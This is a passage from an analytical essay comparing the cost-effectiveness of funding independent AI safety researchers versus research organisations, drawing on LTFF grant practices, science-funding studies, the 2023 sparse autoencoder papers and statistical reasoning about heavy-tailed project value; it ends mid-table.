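One commenter objected that Alexander's rounded figure of $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort, which implies a cost of $20,000 to $25,000. If the extra person is as good as the researcher people had in mind, expanding MATS is a very good deal.

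Another commenter replied that the extra person is normally weaker than the typical one, since a programme with less money would turn away its weakest applicants first. Most MATS scholars have also spent dozens or hundreds of hours learning about the field before they arrive, often through institutions with other funders. The objector conceded some of this but doubted that applicants could be ranked on a single scale. MATS mentors choose their own scholars and rarely compete for the same people, so an extra place can also bring in a mentor who would otherwise be left out. Even if applicants could be ranked that way, the objector thought the correction would only reduce the gap to a factor of three or four.

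MATS's costs have since risen. Ryan Kidd put the cost of an additional fellow at $40,800, and $125,000 is about three times that. This still compares training people with giving a grantmaker money, though, and the graduate might go on to work independently or at an institution.

It's also unclear whether respondents were valuing a whole career or a year of work. If they meant a career, the researcher's salary would be an additional cost on top of the $125,000. If they meant a year, they valued it at less than the $157,000 cost of the Bay Area grant and less than half the cost of the nonprofit job, so by their estimate neither would be worth funding.

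A reader worked out that the median answers also implied that an academic was worth five typical technical researchers, and that one extraordinary technical researcher was worth one and two-thirds new organisations. The reader thought a couple of the implications sounded very wrong. But if respondents were even roughly right about extraordinary researchers, finding such researchers matters more than deciding who should employ them.

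Sempere tried to value researchers from the top down, by dividing the cost of the whole AI safety community by his estimate of how much it had reduced existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). For instance, if 1,000 people each cost $100,000 a year for five years, the total is $500 million. If they reduced the risk by half a percentage point, or 50 basis points, each basis point cost $10 million.

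His actual inputs were wide ranges: 300 to 10,000 people, $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, careers of three to seven years so far, and a risk reduction of 0.01% to 2%. The result was $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, a range of almost 700 to one, which is far wider than the 1.7-fold difference in cost between the Bay Area grantee and the nonprofit employee. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspected the true cost per person was higher and the community smaller. Sempere did the analysis some years before he posted it in 2026, so the pay figures are also out of date.

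### How LTFF compared grants

One LTFF manager guessed that the fund made explicit estimates for at most a fifth of the applications it had to choose between. Another manager made an estimate for independent researchers as a class. It would bear directly on whether they or institutions produce more per dollar, but LTFF doesn't appear to have published it.

Another approach was to compare each application with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. The manager who described it in 2023 first asked how many times as much the proposed grant would cost. If it would cost 1.6 times as much, five grants like it would cost the same as eight breakeven grants. The manager then judged which set would do more good.

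The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) describes hypothetical grants that the fund's managers created by modifying and blending real applications. One is $75,000 for a gifted recent master's graduate to spend nine months on safety evaluations with a senior researcher. Another is $120,000 for someone with a machine learning PhD to spend a year on a new approach to interpretability. Suppose the $75,000 grant is the breakeven one.

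| | Master's graduate (breakeven) | PhD researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one grant | $75,000 | $120,000 |
| Grants for $600,000 | 8 | 5 |
| Assumed chance of a useful result | 10% | 20% |
| Expected useful results | 0.8 | 1.0 |

These probabilities are invented. The PhD researcher needs a success rate above 16%, or 1.6 times the graduate's, to justify the higher price, and the assumed rate is higher than that. At 15%, five grants would produce 0.75 useful results, and the manager should turn the application down.

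The same method works for an organisation. If a nonprofit asks for $300,000 to hire one researcher, the funder could instead make four breakeven grants. The funder then has to judge whether one supervised researcher with a long-term post is better than four recent graduates who may not stay in the field. This is much harder than comparing two individuals, because the nonprofit's employee may produce more now while the graduates have more to learn.

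Head-to-head comparison avoids the need to put an absolute value on research, but it also hides some mistakes. If a manager overrates all independent researchers by the same proportion, their order stays correct, so comparing them with each other won't reveal the error. The error matters only when a grant to a person competes with a grant to an organisation. LTFF specialised in early-stage projects and made few such choices about established nonprofits, so its managers had little chance to discover such an error.

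Long-Term Future Fund managers scored applications from −5 to +5, but the fund explained that they were mainly judging whether a grant would reach the funding threshold, not its expected value per dollar. An application that scored 4 was not necessarily twice as cost-effective as one that scored 2, and managers scored less carefully when the decision was obvious. According to Sempere, they spent around an hour on each grant.

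According to EA Funds, some of LTFF's managers plan to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, so this way of deciding may well outlast the fund.

### Individuals and organisations on one scale

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to value nine grants from the funder, now called Coefficient Giving. Most went to institutions, including Stanford, Oxford and MIRI. One gave scholarships to two individuals, Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, during their degrees. The scholarships cost about $159,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*.

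Participants first compared the grants in pairs, then valued them again by comparing each with a reference grant, and finally made a best guess of each grant's value. One participant's best guesses, scaled so that the values of all nine grants add up to 100, can be used to calculate value per dollar.

| Grants | Cost | Value | Value per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 | 71 | 165 |
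| Scholarships for two individuals | $159,000 | 21.2 | 133 |
| The other seven grants together | $3,555,000 | 7.8 | 2 |

This participant thought the Oxford grant was 3.3 times as valuable as the scholarships. It also cost 2.7 times as much, so it was only about 25% more valuable per dollar. The participant rated both far above the rest, which included grants to universities and nonprofits and a fellowship for PhD students. In this person's view, picking the right recipient mattered far more than choosing between individuals and institutions.

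These numbers are weak evidence. They come from one participant before the group discussion, the Oxford grant was for governance research rather than technical alignment, and the scholars were studying at universities. Sempere also found that a participant's first two estimates of the same grant often had 90% ranges that didn't overlap.

After an hour's discussion, the participants' ranges mostly overlapped, but some were very wide. For the Oxford grant, one ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Another ran from −16 to 54, so it included the possibility that the grant did harm. Sempere took the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy, because social pressure may also make people converge.

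More recently, FutureSearch's *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) applied an AI forecaster, which FutureSearch sells, to 18 proposals that were open for funding at the end of July 2026. The forecaster estimated how likely outsiders were to make serious use of each project's new work by the end of 2028, given no donation, a partial one or the full amount. The zero-donation forecast allows for other donors stepping in, so the difference between it and the other forecasts is an estimate of the counterfactual effect of giving.

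Two of the proposals came from individual researchers, Abram Demski and Thane Ruthenis. The last column below shows the gain from full funding divided by the amount requested.

| Proposal | Request | Chance without donation | Chance with full funding | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| Abram Demski | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 |
| Thane Ruthenis | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 6.5 |
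| Center on Long-Term Risk | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 4.3 |
| Apart Research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 2.7 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Transluce | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |

Of the published figures, these come closest to supporting the funding of individuals over research organisations. The forecasts for Demski and Timaeus concern similar outcomes. One is that two safety groups adopt Demski's research, and the other is that two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend Timaeus's methods. Per dollar, the donation to Demski raises the chance of the forecast outcome about 15 times as much as funding for Timaeus does.

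But the measure is biased towards small projects. Once two groups have used the work, a third or a tenth adds nothing to the forecast. A nonprofit with several researchers might produce five widely used methods and get no more credit than a person who produces one. Timaeus also starts at 46%, so much of what the forecast counts would probably happen without the donation, and the forecast doesn't measure its extra output. Transluce's target is harder to meet than Demski's, because it requires two leading AI companies or government safety institutes to document its tools in official evaluations.

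FutureSearch warns that the outcomes differ in importance and that the order of the proposals doesn't show which are most worthy. The forecaster relied on web research and didn't contact the applicants. A fairer comparison would be based on how many outside groups will use each project's work and how much difference it will make to them, though the second is hard to forecast.

### The debate over a GiveWell for AI safety

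GiveWell estimates the cost-effectiveness of global health charities, partly from field trials. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anything similar existed for AI safety, such as an estimate of how much a $10 million donation would reduce the risk of extinction. People who replied said nothing similar existed.

One respondent argued that analysts would have to make up highly uncertain inputs, that readers would dispute them, and that different inputs would radically change the results, but still thought people should attempt such estimates more often. Someone who had worked at GiveWell pointed out that one study it relies on took eight years, whereas approaches to AI safety can go in and out of fashion within a few. Others mentioned that few donors would use the results, and that publishing criticism of people in a small field takes a thick skin.

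In an earlier discussion, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023), one participant, CEvans, thought the lack of concrete feedback made objective evaluation essentially impossible. Emre Kaplan suggested that no such evaluator exists because people start charity evaluators to challenge how others give, and the donors who fund longtermist projects already belong to the community that would do the evaluating.

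Several people have tried to make these estimates anyway. *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021) set out the questions one would have to answer about each organisation but didn't produce numbers that could be used to rank them. Ranking them would have required resolving the remaining uncertainties and converting every organisation's work into a common unit.

On Manifund, Kniejski proposed to compile papers, citation counts and grants into a rough dataset for $500, or to also contact organisations and publish a searchable database for $2,000. Kniejski planned to compare only organisations with similar goals, and to use citations as the main measure of research. Kidd offered part of the money because he wanted more public analysis of this kind. Austin Chen of Manifund also offered a small donation, but he doubted that Kniejski appreciated the scale of the task and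 questioned whether cost-effectiveness was a good measure for research at all. He suggested publishing one worked example for criticism before collecting all the data.

Kniejski later withdrew, partly because the money seemed better spent elsewhere. Kniejski had also concluded, after further reading, that nobody knows what to do in technical research. The project would have covered only organisations, so even if it had succeeded, it would not have compared them with independent researchers.

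Another attempt, *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, took about 20 hours and considered only nonprofits. It identified 13 that were working on making superintelligent AI safe. Six of them were openly seeking donations, but the writer was unsure how to rank those six. Manifund then built an AI tool to evaluate grants. *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) describes how the team chose criteria, such as the project leaders' expertise, and wanted to see whether the tool could replicate their taste. Such a tool can make grant evaluation cheaper and more consistent, but if its makers overrate independents or organisations, its ratings will probably have the same bias.

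Cheaper evaluation would particularly help individuals. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000 and notes that large funders often find grants of this size hard to evaluate cost-effectively. Sempere's experiment took 20 to 40 hours for nine grants, roughly two to five hours each. At $100 an hour, five hours of evaluation adds 10% to the cost of a $5,000 grant but 0.1% to the cost of a $500,000 one.

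Some people still think useful estimates are possible if analysts state their assumptions. An analyst would set out a view about how AI will develop and which research matters, then estimate what an extra $1 million would achieve if that view were correct. Donors could use the estimate whose assumptions are closest to their own beliefs. To compare independents with organisations, analysts would also have to assume how much supervision improves research, which the existing models leave out.

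Outside scrutiny of the funders has also stalled. Giving What We Can, which assesses charity evaluators and grantmakers, used to rely on LTFF and a Longview fund for its recommendations on catastrophic risk, but both funds are closing. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the organization approached eight possible replacements and that only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for evaluation. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to be evaluated in early 2027, when it should have made enough grants to judge.

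## What do studies of science funding show about people, teams and grant size?

The estimates for alignment rest on very little data, such as eight career changes among AI Safety Camp participants or one person's valuations of nine grants. Researchers who study biomedicine, chemistry and patents can follow hundreds of careers and millions of papers, often for decades, so they can show how freedom, grant size and team size tend to affect research. But hardly any of their work concerns people without an employer, so the findings don't apply directly.

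### Funding a person for years

The best-known evidence for funding people instead of projects comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit that supports biomedical scientists. HHMI usually appoints a scientist for five years, is lenient at the first review and lets the scientist change direction at any time. Scientists it drops get two more years of funding while they look for another source. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared HHMI scientists with similar ones who relied on project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. NIH project grants typically last three to five years, specify what the scientist will deliver and are hard to renew after a failure.

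HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with other high achievers. They started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as earlier high-impact papers, NIH funding and career age. They then dropped 49 people with no good counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

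By this method, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39%, the number in the top 5% by citations by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. That is close to the increase in papers overall, so failures may not have become a larger share of the work, though Azoulay and colleagues see it as a sign of riskier research. The scientists also moved further from their earlier subjects after their appointments than the prize winners did, and worked on newer ones, which is better evidence that they took more risks.

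The two groups did about equally well for three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. Many of LTFF's grants lasted six or twelve months, so those grantees had the same freedom as HHMI scientists but had to produce something almost at once to win a renewal. If AI transforms the world within a few years, even a five-year grant might produce results too late.

The study gives less support to claims about cost-effectiveness. Azoulay and colleagues note that HHMI scientists, who had generous budgets, published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The HHMI scientists also kept their university posts, typically led groups of 10 to 25 people, and met each year to criticise each other's work. The results are a good argument for giving talented people in well-equipped institutions long, flexible funding, but they don't show what those people would have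 achieved if they had left those institutions.

NIH has tried something similar for less money. Its MIRA award funds a scientist's whole research program instead of a single project. According to the Good Science Project, a science policy group, scientists accepted an expected 12% cut in their total funding in return for more time and fewer applications. In unpublished NIH data from 2022, MIRA grantees had "slightly higher productivity" than comparable project grantees. If output were equal on 12% less money, each dollar would buy about 14% more research. That would be a saving from flexibility, though the scientists chose the award and may have differed from those who didn't.

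Flexible funding may also suit some people better than others. *Competitive versus block funding and status contingency effects* (2018) compares the novelty of Japanese research funded by competitive grants with that of research funded from institutions' own budgets. Competitively funded research was more novel only among high-status scientists. Many of LTFF's grantees were still learning the field, so this slightly supports giving beginners a steady post.

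### Many small grants or a few large ones

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, asked whether a funder gets more from one large grant or several small ones. They studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution, and compared each person's grants from the national science council with their papers and citations over four years. They fitted the equation

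impact = a × funding^b

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. If b is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles its impact, and the money achieves more if the funder splits it between two similar people. The published values of b imply these gains from doubling one researcher's grant:

| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 32% | 79% | 31% |
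| Total citations | 69% | 120% | 66% |
| Citations of the best paper | 48% | 73% | 49% |

Giving the extra money to a second, similar researcher would add 100% to papers and total citations. Splitting the money therefore looks much better for producing papers in biology and ecology. The case for splitting is weaker for citations, because none of the three values of b for total citations differed significantly from 1. In chemistry, the larger grant did slightly better.

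Large grants were no better than small ones at producing rare successes. The best paper from a researcher with twice the average funding attracted 14% fewer citations than the best paper from two researchers with average funding. Together, those two researchers also produced 20% more high-impact papers. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences in researchers' impact, and researchers whose grants grew did not improve on average. Their earlier impact predicted their later impact much better than funding did, which suggests that funders should pay more attention to track record than to grant size.

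These grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, while the universities paid the professors. A professor who gets half the grant still has a salary, but an independent researcher who gets half of a one-year stipend has to find another income after six months. The result therefore applies best to small grants for people who already have an income, such as the $1,500 LTFF gave Joshua Clymer for compute. It is weak evidence for splitting a nonprofit's budget into full-time stipends.

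Fortin and Currie may also have underestimated what large grants achieve, because they counted only the grantee's own papers. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022) matched NIH funding to the people employed on research projects and found that the funding's largest effects were on papers that trainees and staff wrote without the lead scientist. Someone working alone has no staff to write such papers, so a funder who compares only the named recipients' papers will undervalue institutions.

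### Salaried staff or outside grantees

NIH also employs scientists in its own laboratories, so researchers can compare how much research a dollar buys from a funder's staff and from its outside grantees. Zheng, Yang and colleagues examined 1,594 in-house projects and 97,054 outside grants from 2009 to 2019 in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*. After adjusting for topic and differences between investigators, they found that the outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar, while the in-house projects produced more citations in clinical research per dollar, a measure closer to what a health agency wants.

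The outside grants were cheap partly because universities covered some of the costs. When Zheng and colleagues raised the grants' indirect costs by 30% to allow for this, the outside grants' advantage in papers shrank and the in-house advantage in clinical citations grew. Independent researchers who accept a low stipend provide a similar hidden subsidy by donating some of their labour.

The study compared two kinds of institution, since the outside grantees worked at universities, medical schools and research institutes. Its lesson for alignment is that the better value for money depended on how success was measured. A funder that mostly wants AI companies to use the research could choose the wrong setting if it relied on a comparison based on papers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that NIH may get more useful work from its own staff because it can hire people whose interests match its goals,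 but they didn't test this. In-house scientists also don't have to spend time applying for grants, whereas an independent researcher on six-month funding has to apply constantly.

### Small teams

People who favour independents often say that small groups have the more original ideas. The main evidence is Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which covers more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The published version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million. Both use a disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on:

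D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The score is 1 if all of these later papers cite the paper without its references, and −1 if they all cite both.

People working alone were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, and 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper, but their papers were rarely among the most disruptive. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' papers across teams of different sizes and controlled for topic. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to act like venture capitalists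 and back many small, largely unconnected efforts.

Even if these results are right, a funder of alignment research has reason to apply them cautiously. The pattern did not hold consistently in engineering and computing, the fields closest to most alignment work, possibly because the data left out conference papers. Wu and colleagues also found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies. They suggest that cautious reviewers, or the need to stick to a proposal, may explain this. Small teams may therefore become less original once funded, at least through an ordinary grant process.

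Later work has cast doubt on the finding that small teams produce more disruptive research. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that, after adjustments for changes in citation practice, disruption rises slightly with team size. Teams of 2 and 25 differed by only 0.09 standard deviations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that this analysis counted only five years of citations, too few for small teams' work to be recognized. When they counted ten years or more, small teams were again more disruptive.

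The strongest challenge comes from a more recent study, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026). Huang and Xie analysed 47 million papers and found that larger teams cite more references, which automatically lowers their disruption scores because a later paper is more likely to cite at least one item on a longer list. They randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted 2 years of citations or 30, so a short citation window can't explain their result.

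They also proposed a new index, which applies the same formula to each reference separately and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index ranked a prize-winning or otherwise celebrated paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list of celebrated papers, compared with 26% to 79% for the old index.

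However, the new index may partly measure fame. Suppose two papers each cite a work that has 100 citations, and 5% of the papers citing each paper also cite that work. If the first paper has 1,000 citations and the second has 20, the first scores 0.86 and the second 0.15. Celebrated papers and, on average, papers by large teams have many citations, so both would tend to score well even if they weren't especially disruptive. Huang and Xie also don't claim that adding people makes research more disruptive. Larger teams may simply have more resources or choose different topics.

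The advantage of small teams is now too doubtful to justify paying more for them. These studies also don't quite compare independents with institutions, because they count a paper's authors, not their employers. A nonprofit's employee writing alone counts as a smaller team than four independents writing together.

### Researchers without an institution

*Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* examined more than half a million patents and found that people working alone, especially those outside organisations, were less likely to produce breakthroughs and more likely to produce very poor inventions. It argues that collaboration helps in both respects. This is some evidence against the hope that independents fail more often but make up for it with a few great successes.

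*Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* argues that whether teams beat lone inventors depends on how easily an invention can be split into parts. By that reasoning, a large training experiment, which several people can divide up, suits a team better than a theory that one person has to understand as a whole. The patent results cover anyone who filed a patent, whereas a funder can turn down the weakest applicants.

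Research on independent scholars adds little evidence. Leiden Madtrics' *Independent researchers* found only two earlier attempts to trace them through publication records. Its own study covers the social sciences and humanities and doesn't compare costs or impact. Many of the people it traced had started at a research organisation, and some moved back and forth between there and independent work, so it would be hard to credit their work to one setting even with better data.

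These studies give a funder a slight reason to choose an extra employee over a full-time independent, based on the patent results and the finding that much of a grant's effect comes through the recipient's colleagues. But no study gives a productivity gain to compare with the break-even ratio of 1.7 in the Bay Area example, and good evidence about the two candidates should easily outweigh a general tendency among inventors.

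The evidence on funding terms gives more support to critics of large institutions. The HHMI results support freedom and patience, and the Canadian results support spreading modest grants among people who already have a salary. A university or nonprofit can offer its staff both. A funder could also support an independent researcher for five years instead of six months, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

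## Can research outputs that differ in kind be compared?

The studies of science funding could count papers, citations and patents because the researchers they covered produced similar things. Alignment researchers produce theorems, benchmarks, forum posts, software and advice that changes how a company trains its models. Even when two teams write papers on the same method within weeks of each other, experts can disagree about which paper is worth more, as they did over the sparse autoencoder papers of autumn 2023.

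### One method, two teams

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to interpret them, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is that the model has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept by a combination of neurons.

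A sparse autoencoder looks for those combinations, which researchers call features. It is a small network that takes a list of activations x, converts it into a list of feature strengths c, and uses c to build a copy of x, written x̂. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is large when the copy is poor, and ‖c‖₁ is large when many features are active. The constant α sets the balance between them. The network therefore learns to describe each input with only a few features, and researchers hope each one will mean something a person can recognise.

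The independent team, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. They found a feature that responds to apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that often comes next. To test features in bulk, they had one AI model describe each feature and another use the description to predict when the feature would be active. Their features scored much better than those from older methods in the model's early layers, but barely better in the last one. Replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's copies also lost information, raising the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

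Anthropic's paper, published on 4 October, covered a simpler language model in much more depth. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion sets of activations, compared with 5 to 50 million for the independents, and made thousands of features public online. Neel Nanda, then outside the project, reproduced the core results on another model.

According to *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, written by a member of the independent team, both groups followed an earlier report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, and each partly replicated the other's work.

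The senior researcher who disagreed with Linchuan Zhang about the two teams thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because only its evidence was strong enough for others to build on. But Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic cited the independents' results as a sign that the method could work on larger models. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and credited the two papers together with establishing the approach, though that doesn't show which paper persuaded people in 2023.

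The overlap also makes it hard to divide the credit between the teams. Suppose either paper alone would have given the field 80% of what the two gave together. Without Anthropic's team, the field would have lost 20% of the value, and it would have lost the same amount without the independent team. Those losses add up to 40%, and either team alone would have provided the other 60%. A reader of the comparison called it a case of multiple discovery, in which no single team is critical. On that view, both teams' funders bought less than they seem to have.

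### What the missing costs rule out

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much research the company got per dollar from its paper, because Anthropic hasn't published what the paper cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's finances before its share offering, but figures such as $16.8 billion of revenue in one quarter of 2026 can't be used to estimate what a few interpretability researchers cost in 2023.

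The cost figures for independents are incomplete too. In October 2023, LTFF granted a total of $83,852 to Logan Smith, Hoagy Cunningham and Aidan Ewart, with the smallest grant going to Ewart. Their paper, the best-known example of independent alignment research, had already appeared, so most of that money probably paid for later work, although Cunningham's grant was partly for drafting a paper on the project. The paper had at least five sources of support. Its acknowledgements list LTFF support for Smith (who published as Logan Riggs), an Open Philanthropy grant for Robert Huben, help from MATS for Cunningham, donated computing from CoreWeave and model credits from OpenAI. The fifth author, Sharkey, worked at an institution, Apollo Research.

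Training costs can still be estimated. Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder in under an hour on one GPU, which would cost about $1 at an assumed rental price. Anthropic used at least 160 times as much data. If training time rises in proportion, a run would take about a week on the same GPU and cost $160, so a hundred runs would cost $16,000. Larger autoencoders would cost more, but salaries were probably a bigger expense than computing.

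If the five independent authors each worked for half a year at LTFF's median rate of $60,000 a year, their salaries would total $150,000. Anthropic's paper has 24 authors, five of them marked as core contributors. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, half a year would cost $1.25 million for the core five and $6 million for all 24. On these rough figures, Anthropic's paper would have to be between 8 and 40 times as valuable as the independents' paper to match it per dollar.

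The top of that range is too high if most authors only helped. Anthropic (2024) put its interpretability team at 17 people, ten of them hired during 2023, so many of the 24 authors probably had other main duties. The bottom may be too low, because Bricken and colleagues had spent significant time on an approach they later abandoned, and the full cost of a success includes the failed attempts before it. The senior researcher's "much more valuable" could mean three times as valuable or thirty times. Without a number for that and a real figure for Anthropic's costs, we can't tell from this case which setting gave better value.

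### What each measure favours

Counting papers favours universities, where careers depend on publishing. Staff at AI companies may do good work that never becomes a paper. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts, and that researchers avoided projects they might not be able to publish. Independent researchers face no such review, but they often have little reason to write for academics. LTFF gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn research they had already posted on LessWrong into an academic publication. A funder who counts papers would credit the whole project to that grant and none of it to the money that paid for the original research.

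Dividing by the number of authors makes the comparison worse. The independents' sparse autoencoder paper comes to 0.2 papers per author and Anthropic's to 0.04, which makes the independents look almost five times as productive. But Anthropic's paper lists one author for importing a dataset and others for building internal tools, and a smaller team might not have listed such people as authors.

Citations tend to favour large organisations, because researchers can only cite work they have heard of. Adam Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference. This gives companies with large audiences an advantage. Work on popular subjects also gets more citations, whether it is independent or institutional. A passing mention counts the same as heavy reliance, so when Lamsiyah and colleagues name the two sparse autoencoder papers side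 by side, each gets one citation.

Judging research by forum posts favours independents and small nonprofits, whose funders and future colleagues read LessWrong. When LTFF gave Nicky Pochinkov $71,695 for a year of research on language models, the planned output was LessWrong posts. Academics get little credit for such posts, and some distrust the site. Company staff may need permission to post. Readers' votes also measure how a post was received at the time. LessWrong's annual review, which looks for posts that have held up over time, should be a better guide, but it still covers only LessWrong posts.

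Measuring research by software use favours whoever releases tools. LTFF paid Bryce Meyer $50,000 to improve open-source tools for interpretability, and download figures could show whether people use them. Those figures would miss most of what AI companies build, because often only their own staff use it. Downloads can also credit the wrong person. Nanda released two trained autoencoders and a tutorial based on Anthropic's paper, so anyone who learned the method that way would be counted as Nanda's user. Over a longer period the advantage may shift to organisations, since software needs maintenance and an independent researcher's grant may run out after six months.

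Measuring success by later hires favours grants to individuals almost by definition, because someone who already works at Anthropic can't be newly hired there. Cunningham, who has appeared as an author on Anthropic's updates about sparse autoencoders, counts as a success. An independent researcher who turns down a job to continue an excellent project looks like a failure by this measure.

Expert ratings can account for quality and for unpublished work. They probably favour organisations, because many senior experts work at one and raters usually know whose work they are judging. Transformer describes a field in which researchers, funders and company staff are often close friends, so some independents benefit from personal connections too. Experts also have no known correct answers to check their ratings against. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability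 and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) point out that it is hard to measure an autoencoder's success when researchers know so little about a real model's true features.

An expert's opinion of a topic can also differ from their opinion of the work. Oliver Habryka had little enthusiasm for the directions Alexander Turner chose, and would have scored Turner's proposals badly on topic alone. Yet he thought the grants to Turner were probably among LTFF's best, in part because the results showed that he had been at least partly wrong.

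Some work can be measured only by expert opinion. LTFF gave an anonymous researcher $17,000 to study the security of new biotechnology, and Zhang thought it might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year. One attraction was that an independent researcher could do the work discreetly, which is harder for an academic who has to publish. If we judged the grant by counting papers, posts or downloads, its value would appear close to zero.

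### A few projects may hold most of the value

Even if we could measure every project's true value, comparing independent and institutional research would still take many projects if a few are worth far more than the rest.

A common way to model this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the (natural) logarithm, then

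mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

and the standard error of the average of n projects, as a fraction of the true mean, is

√(e^(σ²) − 1) ÷ √n

With σ = 2, the mean is e², or about 7.4 times the median. The square root in the second formula is 7.32, so reducing the standard error to 25% of the mean takes (7.32 ÷ 0.25)² projects, or roughly 860. LTFF made a little over 820 grants in total, and many were unrelated to alignment research.

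| σ | Mean ÷ median | Share of total value from the best 10% of projects | Projects needed for a 25% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 39% | 30 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 59% | 140 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 76% | 860 |
| 2.5 | 23 | 89% | 8,300 |

Nobody has measured σ for alignment research, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. At σ = 2, the best 1% of projects account for about 37% of the total value. There is a 70% chance that none of the roughly 35 LTFF grants used earlier to estimate stipends falls in that 1%. An average value estimated from a sample that small would usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

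Comparing two settings is harder than estimating one average. If the nonprofit's projects in the Bay Area example were worth 1.7 times as much on average as independent ones, just enough to break even, a study would need about 1,700 projects from each setting for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance.

Comparing typical projects is much easier. If σ is 2 in both settings, a study that averages the logarithms of project values could detect a 1.7-fold difference between the medians with about 115 projects from each. But the median may be the wrong thing to compare. People who favour independents often say that independents fail more but also have the greater successes, which means a larger σ. If the two medians were equal, but σ was 2.2 for independents and 1.8 for organisations, the average independent project would be worth 2.2 times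 as much as the average organisational one. This gap exceeds the difference in cost, and a study of medians would not detect it.

### Who stays independent

Researchers aren't sorted at random between independent and institutional work. In early 2023 LTFF gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 for interpretability research. The fund manager who assessed the application thought people are generally more productive at safety organisations and encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs there as well, but expected that the competition might keep him out. If many independent researchers are people whom organisations turned down, organisations will look more productive even if working at one doesn't make anyone more productive.

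Organisations can then hire away the most successful independents. Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independents LTFF funded to work on sparse autoencoders. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 independents, 20 produce 10 points of research a year each and 80 produce 2. Organisations employ 50 people who average 5 points, and then hire 15 of the best independents.

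| | Independents' average | Organisations' average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
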